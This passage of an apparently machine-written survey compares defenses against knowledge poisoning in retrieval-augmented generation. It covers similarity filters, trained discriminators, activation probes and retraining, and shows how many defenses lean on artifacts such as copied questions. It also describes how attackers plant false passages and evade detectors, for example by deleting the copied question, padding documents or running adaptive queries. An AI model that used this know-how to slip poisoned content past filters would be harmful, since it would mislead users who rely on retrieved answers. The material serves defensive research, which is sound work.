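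Debate gives a minority document a chance to keep its answer, but the agents can check a claim only against the documents and their parametric knowledge. Because the agents all use the same model, they share the same gaps in that knowledge. The test documents were easy to argue against in one respect, since a passage with a swapped name contains no argument for the false answer. Wang and colleagues did not test documents like those in ToxicRAG, which would give an agent plenty of material to argue from. Three rounds of debate on an average RAMDocs question also take about 20 calls to the model.

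### Treating similarity as a sign of attack

TrustRAG and RAGDefender instead treat close agreement between documents as a sign of poisoning. When an attacker uses the same model and prompt to generate several documents meant to rank highly for one question, the documents tend to have very similar embeddings. In *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) measured an average similarity on MS-MARCO of 0.976 among poisoned passages and 0.309 among genuine ones.

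*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) filters retrieved documents in two stages. The first divides them into two groups by their embeddings and looks for a suspiciously tight group. Before removing that group, the system measures how much wording its members share, to avoid discarding genuine documents grouped with a single poisoned one. In the second stage, the generator writes out information from its training that is relevant to the question, compares it with the remaining documents, drops conflicting or irrelevant material, and answers from whichever source it judges more reliable.

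The table shows attack success on NQ with Llama 3.1 8B, under the attack by Zou and colleagues.

| Poisoning rate | No defense | RobustRAG | TrustRAG, first stage only | TrustRAG, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 27% | 50% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 46% | 2% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 63% | 3% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 75% | 19% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 83% | 6% | 2% |

The first stage helps least at 20% poisoning, where the single poisoned document has no others to be grouped with. The second stage handles that case, but only when the model has some parametric knowledge of the subject. That knowledge probably also accounts for much of the result at high poisoning rates. At 100% poisoning, accuracy was 83%, and the same model scored 70% with no documents.

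RAGDefender, the system of Kim and colleagues, uses no language model to filter. For questions that a single passage can answer, it works like this:

1. It divides the retrieved passages into two groups by their embeddings.
2. It finds the five most prominent words in the whole set and counts the passages that contain at least three of them. If more than half do, it assumes that the larger group is poisoned. Otherwise it assumes that the smaller one is. The size of that group is its estimate, N, of the number of poisoned passages.
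3. It lists the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs of passages, or one pair if N is 1. Each passage's score is the sum of its squared similarities in those pairs.
4. It removes the N passages with the highest scores.

When poisoned passages outnumbered genuine ones four to one on NQ, RAGDefender cut the attack success rate against Gemini 1.5 Pro from 89% to 2%, while RobustRAG cut it to 69%. RAGDefender also worked when the attacker tried to make the poisoned passages less similar to each other, reducing that attack's success rate on MS-MARCO from 97% to 15%.

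In these tests, genuine passages rarely agreed closely enough for the filter to mistake them for an attack. Each NQ question came with one passage that answered it and four that were only loosely related, so the genuine passages were unlikely to form a tight group. *GuardRAG* tests its own cluster filter on results that contained no poisoned documents but included several paraphrases of correct passages. The filter removed 36% of the genuine documents, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%.

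Li and colleagues measured this problem most clearly with CoordGuard, a filter that scores the tightest group of passages that closely match the question. Across seven embedding models, its AUROC for telling poisoned search results from clean ones was between 0.66 and 0.74. Removing the group whenever one formed cut attack success from 58% to 17%, but it also removed passages for about 90% of clean questions, and accuracy on those questions fell from 33% to 19%. A more cautious setting kept clean accuracy at 32% but let 33% of attacks succeed. CoordGuard separated poisoned results from clean ones much less well than the similarity figures of Kim and colleagues suggest, probably because the poisoned passages varied more in wording and the genuine ones were often about the same subject.

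An attacker can also avoid planting a group of similar documents. In *CleanBase*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) search the whole corpus in advance for sets of at least three mutually similar documents, so an attacker who plants only two per question escapes detection. *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (2026) describes genuine documents altered to contain falsehoods, which blend in with the rest of the documents instead of forming a separate cluster. Weller and colleagues simulated this kind of attack by editing Wikipedia pages.

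### The same five documents, two verdicts

Suppose a user asks who directs a small museum, and the retriever returns eight passages. Five closely resemble one another and name Okafor. The other three have little in common except that they name Lindqvist. (The example is invented.)

A majority vote picks Okafor, five to three. With a perfect contradiction checker, ReliabilityRAG keeps the five passages because they are the largest set without contradictions, and drops the other three.

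RAGDefender divides the eight passages into a group of five similar ones and a group of three. If the group of five supplies the most prominent words, more than half of the passages contain them, so the filter treats the larger group as poisoned and sets N to 5. The ten most similar pairs are then the ten pairs within that group, so RAGDefender removes all five passages and the generator answers "Lindqvist".

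Both methods follow their rules correctly, and the right answer depends on facts that neither one examines.

| Where the five passages came from | Correct answer | Vote or ReliabilityRAG | RAGDefender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reporters who checked separately | Okafor | Right | Wrong |
| Five reprints of one accurate story | Okafor | Right, but with too much confidence | Wrong |
| One attacker | Lindqvist | Wrong | Right |
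| Honest pages from before a change of director | Lindqvist | Wrong | Right |

Other defenses disagree in the same way. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) describes a filter that removes documents too close to the center of a cluster. *RAGSentinel* (2026) estimates the center of an assumed benign majority and measures how far each document lies from it. Changing the similarity threshold cannot settle the disagreement, because the same embeddings are compatible with every row of the table.

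### Origin, dates and signs of independence

Information about where the documents came from could settle it. The most direct way to use this information is to give the generator only one document from each group of copies. Metales and colleagues tried this on 15,084 real news articles into which they had inserted claims. It reduced the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from between 57% and 67% to 9% for plain copies, 14% for reworded copies and 34% for reworded copies with invented details. It also reduced the share of true claims that phi4 accepted by 2.4 percentage points. RAGDefender treats a group of copies as suspicious, whereas this method counts the group as a single document.

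Finding the copies is the hard part. Text matching linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the versions that a language model had reworded. For those, Metales and colleagues measured the share of names in a report that were missing from an earlier, similar one. A reporter who gathers information separately usually adds names, while a rewrite adds few. This test separated rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98 to 0.99) but detected only 17% of the articles that real newsrooms had derived from a shared source. It fails on invented details because they look like new reporting, which explains the 34%.

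Dates would help distinguish a changed fact from an error. If all the pages that name Okafor are older than those that name Lindqvist, a change of director becomes more likely than an error. But an attacker can print any date on a page. The date the operator's crawler first fetched the page is harder to fake, and five similar pages that appeared in one week on previously unknown sites deserve more suspicion than five that appeared over ten years on established ones. Breaking news produces similar bursts, so timing is only weak evidence of an attack. The museum's own staff page would be better evidence of who the director is than any number of other pages that mention one.

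Metales and colleagues do not solve the case where outlets agree on a false claim and each write it up without copying the others. On the open web, an operator may have no record that connects the outlets. But a company that searches its own files can log who added each document and count contributors instead of documents, so an insider who uploads five files counts only once.

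## Training a discriminator to mark false documents

Developers train a discriminator on examples of genuine and false documents, and it then classifies each retrieved document as one or the other. It works from the text, so operators can use it without records of who added each document. Such records can help an operator decide which sources to trust, but many operators don't have them. Because the discriminator classifies each document separately, it is no more likely to accept a false document when other false documents agree with it.

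A discriminator can identify a false document only from its parametric knowledge or from traces that the falsification left in the text. A model that learned in training who founded Victoria's Secret can use that knowledge to recognize a wrong name. A trace might be a name that doesn't fit the rest of the paragraph. Traces are easier to learn, but they disappear when an attacker writes more carefully.

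Developers have to make training examples, choose a model, train it and decide how the system should use its predictions. Hong and colleagues did all of this in 2023, after finding that GPT-3.5 could barely detect false passages when prompted to. Most later designs change one of their choices.

### Making false documents to learn from

Labeled false documents are scarce, so developers usually make them by altering genuine ones. Each false document then covers the same subject as its original, so the discriminator cannot use topic to distinguish them.

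In the cheaper of Hong and colleagues' two methods, software finds the correct answer in a retrieved passage and replaces it with a random one of the same type (person, place, organization, date or number). About 51,000 of the 79,168 NQ training questions have an answer of one of these types.

Swapping names or dates in a document can leave details that don't fit the surrounding text. In one altered passage, Patrick Denham founds Victoria's Secret with "his wife Gaye Raymond", and the next sentence still calls the founder Raymond. In another, a football team plays its "between 1652 and 1674" season. Hong and colleagues examined the documents for 64 questions and found such mismatches in 27.5% of the altered documents. A swap can also produce a true sentence that is labeled false, as when "Mark Twain" replaces "Samuel Clemens".

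To avoid these problems, they also had a language model rewrite passages so that they no longer supported the right answer, and published the result as a dataset called MacNoise. In the MacNoise version of the Victoria's Secret passage, John Thompson founds the company with his wife, Gaye Thompson. None of the rewrites they examined had a mismatch. Nearly half were small local edits. About a quarter replaced the answer and adjusted the details around it, and the others rewrote most of the passage or added sentences to support the false answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the training set and GPT-4, a stronger model, wrote the test set, which made the test harder.

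MacNoise still has a weakness. All its false passages come from a language model and all its genuine ones from Wikipedia, so a detector of machine-written text could score well even if it couldn't tell true claims from false ones. Hong and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that text from a language model has its own quirks.

Developers must also choose how many documents to alter. Hong and colleagues altered 30%, 50% or 75% of the passages that contained the answer, which was roughly 15%, 25% or 35% of all passages because only about half contained it. They trained a separate model at each level and tested it at that level, but an operator rarely knows how much of a corpus is false.

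### A classifier inside the generator

Hong and colleagues built their discriminator into FiD, the generator that Weller and colleagues had used to test redundancy checks. FiD has an encoder, which converts each passage separately, together with the question, into a set of numbers, and a decoder, which generates the answer from all these encodings. The discriminator, placed between them, is a single layer of weights that takes one passage's encoding and outputs p, the probability that the passage is false. One layer is enough because the encoder has already done most of the processing. Their version of FiD had 220 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

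They trained the discriminator and FiD together by minimizing the sum of three losses:

L = L_qa + L_bce + L_contra

- The answer loss, L_qa = −log p_dec(y | H), is low when the decoder gives the correct answer y a high probability after reading H, the encodings of all the passages.
- The classification loss, L_bce, is the average penalty over the passages. The penalty is −log p for a false passage and −log(1 − p) for a genuine one, so a confident mistake costs the most.
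- The contrastive loss is L_contra = −log(Σ_false e^p / Σ_all e^p). The upper sum covers the false passages retrieved for a question, and the lower sum covers all of its passages. The loss is low when the false passages get higher values of p than the genuine ones beside them.

The contrastive loss is included because most passages are genuine. Suppose one of five passages is false, and the discriminator outputs 0.1 for all of them. It classifies four correctly, so the classification loss is only 0.54. The contrastive loss is 1.61, the value whenever all five passages get the same output. If the output for the false passage rises to 0.9, the classification loss falls to 0.11 and the contrastive loss to 1.03.

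This third loss made little difference. On 256 questions with swapped answers, average EM was 38.2 without a discriminator, 43.0 with the classification loss and 44.3 when the contrastive loss was added. The contrastive loss therefore gained about three more correct answers on average, and it did not improve the classification.

FiD keeps the passages that its discriminator marks as false, but its decoder learns to give them less attention, because training changes the encodings so that they carry information about whether a passage looks false. Hong and colleagues also use the discriminator's results with GPT-3.5, by listing the suspect passages in its prompt and then stating that the answer should come from the others. An operator can therefore train a small discriminator for use with a large model that is available to them only through an API.

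### Results on swapped and rewritten passages

The table shows EM on 1,830 NQ test questions with swapped answers. Because both generators are old, the figures are mainly of historical interest.

| Passages altered | FiD | FiD with discriminator | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with verdicts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 63.2 | 53.2 | 56.3 |
| 15% | 47.7 | 51.8 | 45.0 | 49.2 |
| 25% | 40.0 | 45.6 | 37.8 | 41.6 |
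| 35% | 30.6 | 36.4 | 24.2 | 28.6 |
| Average | 45.4 | 49.3 | 40.1 | 43.9 |

FiD gained four to six points when some passages were false and lost nothing when all were genuine. GPT-3.5's gains are harder to interpret because it also gained 3.1 points when all passages were genuine and there was nothing to detect. The prompt with the discriminator's verdicts included a worked example of picking out passages before answering, which may have helped regardless of the verdicts.

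With 35% of passages altered, GPT-3.5 scored 28.6 with the discriminator's help. It scored 36.8 with no documents at all.

On MacNoise, the discriminator detected 63% to 69% of the false passages and wrongly marked roughly 0.3% to 1.6% of the rest. Of the passages it marked, 96% to 98% were false. Yet on the 256-question sample, replacing GPT-3.5's own near-random guesses about which passages were false with the discriminator's predictions raised exact-match accuracy by only 0.8 to 2 points, or two to five more correct answers.

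Hong and colleagues blame the false passages that the discriminator missed and GPT-3.5's tendency to rely on whatever is in its prompt. The test design probably contributed too, because each alteration removes a correct answer as well as adding a false one. At the highest level, three quarters of the passages with the answer were altered, so even a perfect discriminator would often have left GPT-3.5 with none that still contained it. A good discriminator should help more against an attacker who can only add documents.

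The discriminator also worked on TriviaQA, although its training questions all came from NQ. On MacNoise passages for TriviaQA, with 15% altered, its precision was still 94%, but it detected only 42% of the false passages. EM nevertheless rose more than on NQ. Averaged over all levels of alteration, including clean passages, EM rose from 50.2 to 55.8 for FiD and from 57.3 to 64.7 for GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5 could already answer many of these questions without documents, scoring 64.1. With 25% or 35% of passages altered, GPT-3.5 with the discriminator still scored lower than it did without documents.

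The discriminator needed training examples of both swapped answers and rewritten passages to handle both. A discriminator trained on only one kind of false document may therefore fail to catch another.

### Reading the reranker's or the generator's internal state

Developers can attach a small classifier to a model that the system already runs instead of training an encoder. *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) presents CEG-RAG, which uses the reranker. Its classifier takes as input the numbers in the reranker's last layer, from which the reranker computes its relevance score. These numbers hold much more information than the score, which doesn't help on its own because poisoned passages are designed to score well.

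The classifier learns from labels that mark whole sets of retrieved passages as poisoned or clean, a technique called multiple-instance learning. By comparing many poisoned and clean sets, it learns which passages account for the difference, so nobody has to label passages individually. When the classifier finds a poisoned set, the system removes the most suspicious passages and replaces them with lower-ranked ones.

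CyberScienceLab's code release, *CEG-RAG*, gives results for each dataset. The tests used Zou and colleagues' attack, with five poisoned passages per targeted question, and Llama-3-8B as the generator, with three passages in its prompt.

| | MS-MARCO | NQ | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned sets detected | 98% | 95% | 85% |
| Poisoned passages detected | 98% | 94% | 88% |
| Attack success after repair | 11% | 6% | 16% |
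| Correct answers after repair | 50% | 41% | 14% |

Moradi and colleagues report that attack success fell by 88.74% on average. That figure equals 100% minus the average success rate after repair, which implies that every attack in the test succeeded before the defense. This is a fair way to test a repair, but the percentage would not apply to an ordinary mix of questions.

The last row matters more to users. On HotpotQA, CEG-RAG stopped most of the attacks but seldom recovered the correct answer. About 70% of the answers after repair were neither correct nor the attacker's. HotpotQA questions need two facts, and the lower-ranked passages that replace the poisoned ones may supply neither.

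Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, look for signs of poisoning in the generator itself. As the generator finishes reading its prompt, just before it writes the answer, RevPRAG records the activations (the internal numbers) for the last word or word fragment in every layer. A small neural network condenses them into a shorter list of numbers. Its training uses groups of three examples: an anchor a, an example p of the same class and an example n of the other class. The loss is

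L = max(D(a, p) − D(a, n) + margin, 0)

where D is distance. It reaches zero once the anchor is closer to its own class than to the other by at least the margin. To classify a new answer, RevPRAG finds the nearest of 100 labeled examples and copies its label.

RevPRAG caught 97% to 99.9% of the poisoned answers across three datasets and five generators, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 2 13B. Its false-positive rate was mostly between 0.1% and 2.5%, but reached 6% to 7% on HotpotQA with the two Llama 2 models. Detection stayed above 96% when the attacker planted anywhere from one to all five of the retrieved texts. The classifier itself takes about 2 milliseconds per answer.

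These figures come from an unusually clear-cut task, because every example in the training data was either a correct answer based on accurate documents or the attacker's answer based on poisoned ones. Real systems also give partial answers and make mistakes that no attacker caused, and Tan, Luan and colleagues do not report how RevPRAG would classify these. RevPRAG also flags the answer without identifying the document responsible, so the system would have to refuse or answer again without documents. It needs access to the generator's activations, which providers of closed models have but their customers do not.

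The same paper compares RevPRAG with classifiers that judge the retrieved text, using Llama 3 8B as the generator. The discriminator by Hong and colleagues caught 80% to 82% of cases, with a false-positive rate of 10% to 11%. An ordinary text classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, caught 95% to 98%, with a false-positive rate of 2% to 7%. On HotpotQA, it came within two percentage points of RevPRAG on both measures. For this attack, the text alone was enough to detect most cases, and reading activations mainly reduced false alarms.

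Text classifiers do far worse when the fakes resemble genuine passages. In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier based on BERT, a similar small model, on genuine NQ passages and rewrites with false facts, reversed claims or faulty reasoning. It caught only 22% to 23% of the rewrites, with a precision of about 85%. Its AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Two similar classifiers caught 95% of the fakes in one test and 23% in another, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without a description of the fakes.

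### Training the retriever to rank false passages lower

RAGuard, which Kumar and colleagues published in July 2026, is unrelated to the 2025 system of the same name. Its main trained component is the retriever. For each question q, the training data include a genuine passage d⁺ and a poisoned rewrite d⁻, and the loss is

L = max(0, s(q, d⁻) − s(q, d⁺) + 0.2)

where s is the similarity score that the retriever uses for ranking. If the genuine passage scores 0.70 and the rewrite 0.65, the loss is 0.15, and training pushes the scores apart until the gap is at least 0.2. Questions without a poisoned rewrite get a random genuine passage as d⁻.

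The idea is attractive because a poisoned passage that ranks low never reaches the generator, and the retriever runs no slower than before. The detailed results don't support the claim in the paper's summary that this training reduces attack success without eliminating it. The table gives the number of successful attacks, calculated from the published rates. An attack counted as successful only if a poisoned passage ranked above the genuine one and misled the generator.

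| Share of corpus entries poisoned | Questions with a poisoned passage among the candidates | Successful attacks, ordinary retriever | Successful attacks, retriever trained on poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 2 | 3 |
| 10% | 69 | 7 | 5 |
| 20% | 139 | 4 | 9 |
| 30% | 190 | 10 | 13 |

The trained retriever did better than the ordinary one only at 10% poisoning. In total, it let through 30 attacks and the ordinary one let through 23, but with numbers this small the two may be equally good. The training did help the retriever find genuine passages. At 10% poisoning, the right passage was among the top five for 32% of questions, up from 26%. Kumar and colleagues warn that the retriever may partly have memorized which passages go with the training questions.

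This approach seems unlikely to help much. A dense retriever computes a passage's embedding before it sees any question. To rank "Roy Raymond founded Victoria's Secret" above the same sentence with another name, it would have to store the founder's name in its parameters. The retriever here is a small model built to compare meanings, and it would have to do the same for every other fact in the corpus.

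RAGuard's other component needs no training. It generates an answer from all the retrieved passages, then generates another with each passage left out in turn. Each passage i gets a score:

A_i = (1 − s_i) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔH_i)

Here s_i is the similarity between the answer from all the passages and the answer without passage i, and ΔH_i is how much the generator's uncertainty falls when that passage is removed. The system removes the passage with the highest score and answers again. If one of five passages names Tim Cook as OpenAI's chief executive and removing it changes the answer to Sam Altman, that passage gets a high score.

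With this filter, no attack succeeded at 10% or 30% poisoning. But the undefended retrievers had let through at most 13 attacks in those conditions, and Kumar and colleagues did not test the stronger attack by Zou and colleagues. Two poisoned passages that agree would defeat the filter, because removing either one leaves the false answer in place. A genuine passage that is the only source of the right answer also gets a high score. Scoring five passages takes six calls to the generator. Kumar and colleagues also trained a classifier on these leave-one-out signals and reached an AUROC of 0.81, but some of its inputs compared the answers with the correct one, which a live system does not have.

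### Training the generator to cope with bad documents

*RbFT* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2025) trains the generator on two tasks instead of using a separate discriminator. The generator learns to label each retrieved document as helpful, related but unhelpful, irrelevant, or false, and to answer the question correctly even when some or all of the documents are bad. The training set has 20,000 questions from NQ, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, and a small language model wrote the false documents by changing the answers in real ones. At run time the generator answers directly, so the method needs no extra calls or threshold.

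The table shows average EM on the three datasets for Llama 3.2 3B. False documents replaced none, about 40% or all of the retrieved documents.

| Training | None false | 40% false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 43.8 | 32.8 | 9.0 |
| Labeling documents, and answering from the original ones | 49.7 | 41.3 | 22.7 |
| Answering despite bad documents | 42.7 | 39.9 | 30.3 |
| Both tasks (RbFT) | 48.4 | 44.2 | 33.8 |

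Training the model to label documents helped most when some genuine documents were still present, while training it to answer from bad documents helped most when there were no good ones. Unlike most defenses, RbFT also improved performance on unaltered documents.

The most surprising result is that the trained model scored 33.8 when given only false documents, above the 26.5 that the original model scored with no documents. It could hardly have learned the answers from those documents. Perhaps related passages helped it recall what it already knew, as Tu and colleagues suggest. But the trained model had also practiced on thousands of questions in the style of the test, which the original model had not. Such practice can raise EM by itself, for example by teaching the model to give short answers. A fairer baseline would be a model trained on the same number of questions without documents,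 which the paper doesn't include.

The approach works only if the operator can change the generator's weights. Tu and colleagues tested only two models with 3 billion parameters, so the gain for a much larger model is unknown.

### Dropping, weighting or labeling a suspect document

Once a discriminator has marked a document, the system can drop it, reduce the generator's attention to it, or leave it in the prompt with a label. A dropped document can do no harm, but if the discriminator was wrong, the system loses a genuine source. With a label, the generator can still use a document that was marked by mistake, and the method works through any API, but false text stays in the prompt. Reducing attention is a compromise between the two that requires access to the generator's internals.

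*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the three on questions that require combining facts, with one false document added per question. The verdicts were credibility scores from a language model not specially trained for the task. The table gives EM for Llama 3 8B on 1,000 questions per dataset. The "ideal scores" column shows a best case, in which the scores presumably reflect which documents were really false.

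| Use of the scores | HotpotQA, ideal scores | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 19.3 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| Label the documents | 48.4 | 38.5 | 23.4 | 15.3 |
| Drop suspect documents | – | 38.6 | 23.4 | 15.3 |
| Lower their weight (a method called CrAM) | 50.8 | 33.4 | 19.2 | 8.3 |
| Score single claims (ReliableRAG) | 53.4 | 40.3 | 29.9 | 19.5 |

Using the scores in any way worked much better than ignoring them. The comparison doesn't show whether labeling documents or dropping them is better. On two of the datasets, the results of the two methods match to the second decimal place with all three generators tested, which suggests that the generator received nearly the same prompt in both cases. Lowering the documents' weight worked well with ideal scores, but its performance fell the most when the scores came from a real model.

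ReliableRAG itself rates claims instead of documents. A false document often contains many true statements, and dropping it discards them all. A language model first breaks each document into claims with a subject, a relation and an object. It then checks whether the subject and object exist and whether the relation between them is real, and gives the claim a credibility score from 0 to 10. The claim that Albert Einstein was the first recipient of the Nobel Prize in Physics, in 1921, fails on the relation, although Einstein and the prize are both real. For each question, the system ranks the claims by

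R = α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility

with α set to 0.4. If both quantities run from 0 to 1, a claim with a relevance of 0.8 and a credibility of 0.2 scores 0.44, and one with 0.6 and 0.9 scores 0.78. The system then links the best claims into chains that lead to an answer, such as one claim that identifies a company's founder and another that gives the founder's birthplace.

With real scores, ReliableRAG beat labeling by under two points on HotpotQA and by four to seven on the other datasets. Some of that lead is unrelated to false documents. Ordinary RAG scored only 23.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA before Jiang and colleagues added the false document, so linking claims into chains must help with these questions even without false documents. A second version of ReliableRAG scored 32.3 on HotpotQA with real scores, worse than labeling.

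The quality of the scores matters more than how they are used. Replacing ideal scores with real ones lowered performance on HotpotQA by 10 to 17 points, more than the gap between the best and worst ways of using them. The language model that assigns the scores relies on what it learned in training, so it can reject a false claim about Einstein but has no basis for deciding which of two people directs a small museum.

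## Whether a discriminator's test results carry over to real use

Researchers make nearly all the false documents in these tests themselves, and a discriminator can score well by recognizing signs of their method, such as a machine-written style, an unusual length or a copied phrase. A real attacker may not leave the same signs, so a high score carries over to real use only if the discriminator responded to the falsehood itself.

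### Machine-written text and false text

In *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, Pan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-based classifier on 12,000 passages and tested it on 3,000, to detect fakes among the top ten passages for their Wikipedia questions. As in the MacNoise dataset, a language model wrote all of the fakes and none of the genuine passages, and they describe the task as telling machine-written text from human-written text. A detector that did this perfectly would flag an accurate summary written by a chatbot and miss a lie written by a person.

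They also trained a second version on other machine-written text, a collection of GPT-3's Wikipedia-style articles that they chose to match the test in genre, topic and length. The table gives the AUROC for both versions.

| Kind of false text | Trained on the same kind | Trained on other machine-written text |
|---|---|---|
| A document written to support a false answer | 0.997 | 0.648 |
| A genuine passage with a few details changed | 0.914 | 0.507 |
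| The false answer repeated in ten wordings | 0.998 | 0.526 |

The second version performed close to chance on two of the three kinds, so the detector had not even learned to recognize machine-written text in general. Pan and colleagues point out that an operator won't know which model an attacker uses, so can't count on having matching examples.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, tested this kind of shortcut more directly. They trained misinformation detectors on data in which an irrelevant feature accompanied one label, then tested them with the pairing reversed. When the feature was whether a language model had rewritten the text, the average accuracy of a classifier based on DeBERTa, another small language model, fell from 80.2% to 11.2% across 16 datasets. Guessing would score about 50%, so the classifier must have relied on the rewriting and largely ignored the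 content. A complete reversal is harsher than an operator is likely to meet. Large models that Wan and colleagues simply prompted for a verdict lost only one to four points, but they had started at 54% and 59%.

The same shortcut causes false alarms. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) reviews research in which detectors labeled genuine news as fake after a language model had paraphrased it. These errors will become more common as honest writers make more use of AI to edit their pages.

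### How the RAGuard filter works

A filter does not need a trained classifier to depend on such cues. RAGuard, the 2025 system that Cheng, Sun and colleagues describe in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, uses three simple measurements:

1. It retrieves 15 passages instead of the usual 5 and splits each into two halves.
2. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, measures the perplexity of each half. RAGuard removes the passage if the difference between the halves is in the top or bottom 2.5% of a reference sample, or if the higher of the two values is in the top 2.5%.
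3. It also removes the passage if its similarity to the question is in the top 2.5%.
4. The generator receives the five highest-ranked passages that remain.

The perplexity tests check for text that reads unevenly, and the similarity test checks for text written to match a question. Against the attack by Zou and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues report a miss rate of 3.8% and a false-positive rate of 2.8% on NQ, and 5.9% and 9.9% on HotpotQA.

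The similarity test cannot have worked exactly as the paper describes. The reference sample is 1,000 random texts from the corpus, and the 15 best matches among millions of texts will almost always be more similar to the question than 97.5% of random ones, so the rule as written would remove nearly every passage. The experiments presumably used a different reference for this test.

The paper also includes a theorem that guarantees an accuracy of at least 1 − exp(−ck), where k is the number of passages the generator receives. Here c = x(½ − x)²/3, and x is the chance that a retrieved passage is poisoned and gets past the filters. Since c is at most 1/162, at x = 1/6, the guaranteed accuracy with five passages is at most about 3%. The guarantee falls to zero as the filters approach perfection. The evidence that RAGuard works therefore comes from its measured results.

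### A question copied into the poisoned text

Kumar and Sahaym (2026) argue in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* that results like these reflect how the poisoned documents were written more than how well the filters work. The code that Zou and colleagues released puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every poisoned passage, which helps the passage rank highly. Genuine passages rarely contain a user's exact question, so a filter can catch the poisoned ones by detecting the copied question, whatever the rest of the passage claims.

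Kumar and Sahaym checked how the poisoned documents were made in 21 published evaluations of defenses, which covered many of the best-known systems. In eight evaluations, including those of TrustRAG, RAGDefender and SeCon-RAG, the poisoned documents contained the target question. In five others, including those of RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and RADAR, they had a different giveaway, such as a false statement repeated up to ten times. In one of those five, every genuine document had 100 words and the poisoned ones had 119 to 162, so counting words gave an AUROC of 0.999. Two evaluations used neither cue, and the published material on the remaining six was not enough to tell. Twelve of the 21 report no false-positive rate at the threshold they use.

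They then deleted the copied question from Zou and colleagues' NQ passages, leaving every other word as it was. The retriever still found 93% of the passages. The table shows what several filters missed before and after the deletion, with false-positive rates in parentheses.

| Filter | With the copied question | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% (6.5%) | 76.3% (6.1%) |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% (2.5%) | 17.2% (11.7%) |
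| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% (14.9%) | 7.0% (15.3%) |
| Perplexity of the whole passage | 100% (0.5%) | 100% (0.5%) |
| A search for the question in the passage | 0% (2.5%) | 88.2% (2.3%) |

RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. The method in the last row only checks whether the passage contains the question, so it is not a serious defense. But before the deletion, it caught every poisoned passage at a false-positive rate of 2.5%, and none of the published filters in the test did as well.

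RAGDefender and TrustRAG lost less because the five passages planted for each question still resemble one another after the deletion. That similarity is also specific to one attack, and it is absent when an attacker plants a single document.

The exact figures are tentative because each comes from 40 questions and a corpus of about 24,000 documents. In a corpus of millions, fewer poisoned passages would still be retrieved after the copied question was deleted. Kumar and Sahaym also had to rebuild RAGuard from its description, which may be why it missed 19.1% of the poison in their test but only 3.8% in the original one. But they used the same rebuilt filter before and after the deletion, so the rebuilding cannot explain the jump to 76.3%.

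### A good ranking with a useless threshold

Kumar and Sahaym also trained their own detector, a small neural network that estimates the probability that a document is poisoned. Its inputs include the document's length and its overlap with the question. It made no errors on a medical corpus, but Kumar and Sahaym had generated the poisoned documents in that corpus from a template, and these were so much shorter than the genuine ones that length alone separated the two groups perfectly.

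They then padded the poisoned documents to a normal length with shuffled words from genuine ones, leaving the false claims and copied questions in place. The detector's AUROC was still high, at 0.953, but at its set threshold the detector missed 98.6% of the poisoned documents.

Both numbers can be true because AUROC measures only the order of the scores. In an invented example, every genuine document scores 0.001, every poisoned one scores 0.02, and the threshold is 0.5. The AUROC is a perfect 1 because every poisoned document outscores every genuine one, but the filter removes nothing because no score reaches the threshold.

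In the real test, the detector had learned to treat short documents as poisoned. Padding made the poisoned documents long, so their scores dropped far below the threshold, though most still scored higher than the genuine documents. A threshold that allowed a 5% false-positive rate would have reduced the miss rate to 32.1%. In a separate run, removing document length from the detector's inputs cut the miss rate from 98.8% to 2.6% and raised the AUROC from 0.962 to 0.999.

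This failure was partly due to the choice of model. A classifier built from decision trees, given the same inputs, caught every padded document. Shuffled words are also easy to detect, and a perplexity filter caught all of these documents too. The experiment is best read as showing that an operator can't tell from a published AUROC how many false documents a working filter would stop.

Lowering the threshold cannot help if the detector no longer ranks poisoned passages above genuine ones. When Kumar and Sahaym took genuine passages, changed only the fact in question and matched the usual length, their detector's AUROC was 0.518 on NQ and 0.511 on a financial corpus. Wikipedia vandals make this kind of edit. Dahal and Xiong found the same problem in two of the retrieval-score detectors they tested, whose AUROC fell from 0.999 with one poisoned passage per question to 0.46 with five.

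An adaptive attacker did even better against Kumar and Sahaym's detector, getting 97.7% of the documents through. The attacker could submit up to 500 versions of each document and learn whether each version got through.

### What an ordinary reranker stops

A reranker might detect clumsily assembled attack text. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained rerankers only on ordinary questions and genuine documents, then tested them against attacks that planted five documents per question. Before reranking, they added the target question to every candidate passage so that a copy of it in the poisoned text gave no advantage. A deployed system could do the same with the user's question. The table shows attack success on NQ with Llama-3-8B as the generator.

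| Attack | No reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| CorruptRAG, simpler version | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| CorruptRAG, more fluent version | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| The attack by Zou and colleagues | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| Plain disinformation | 37.0% | 27.6% |

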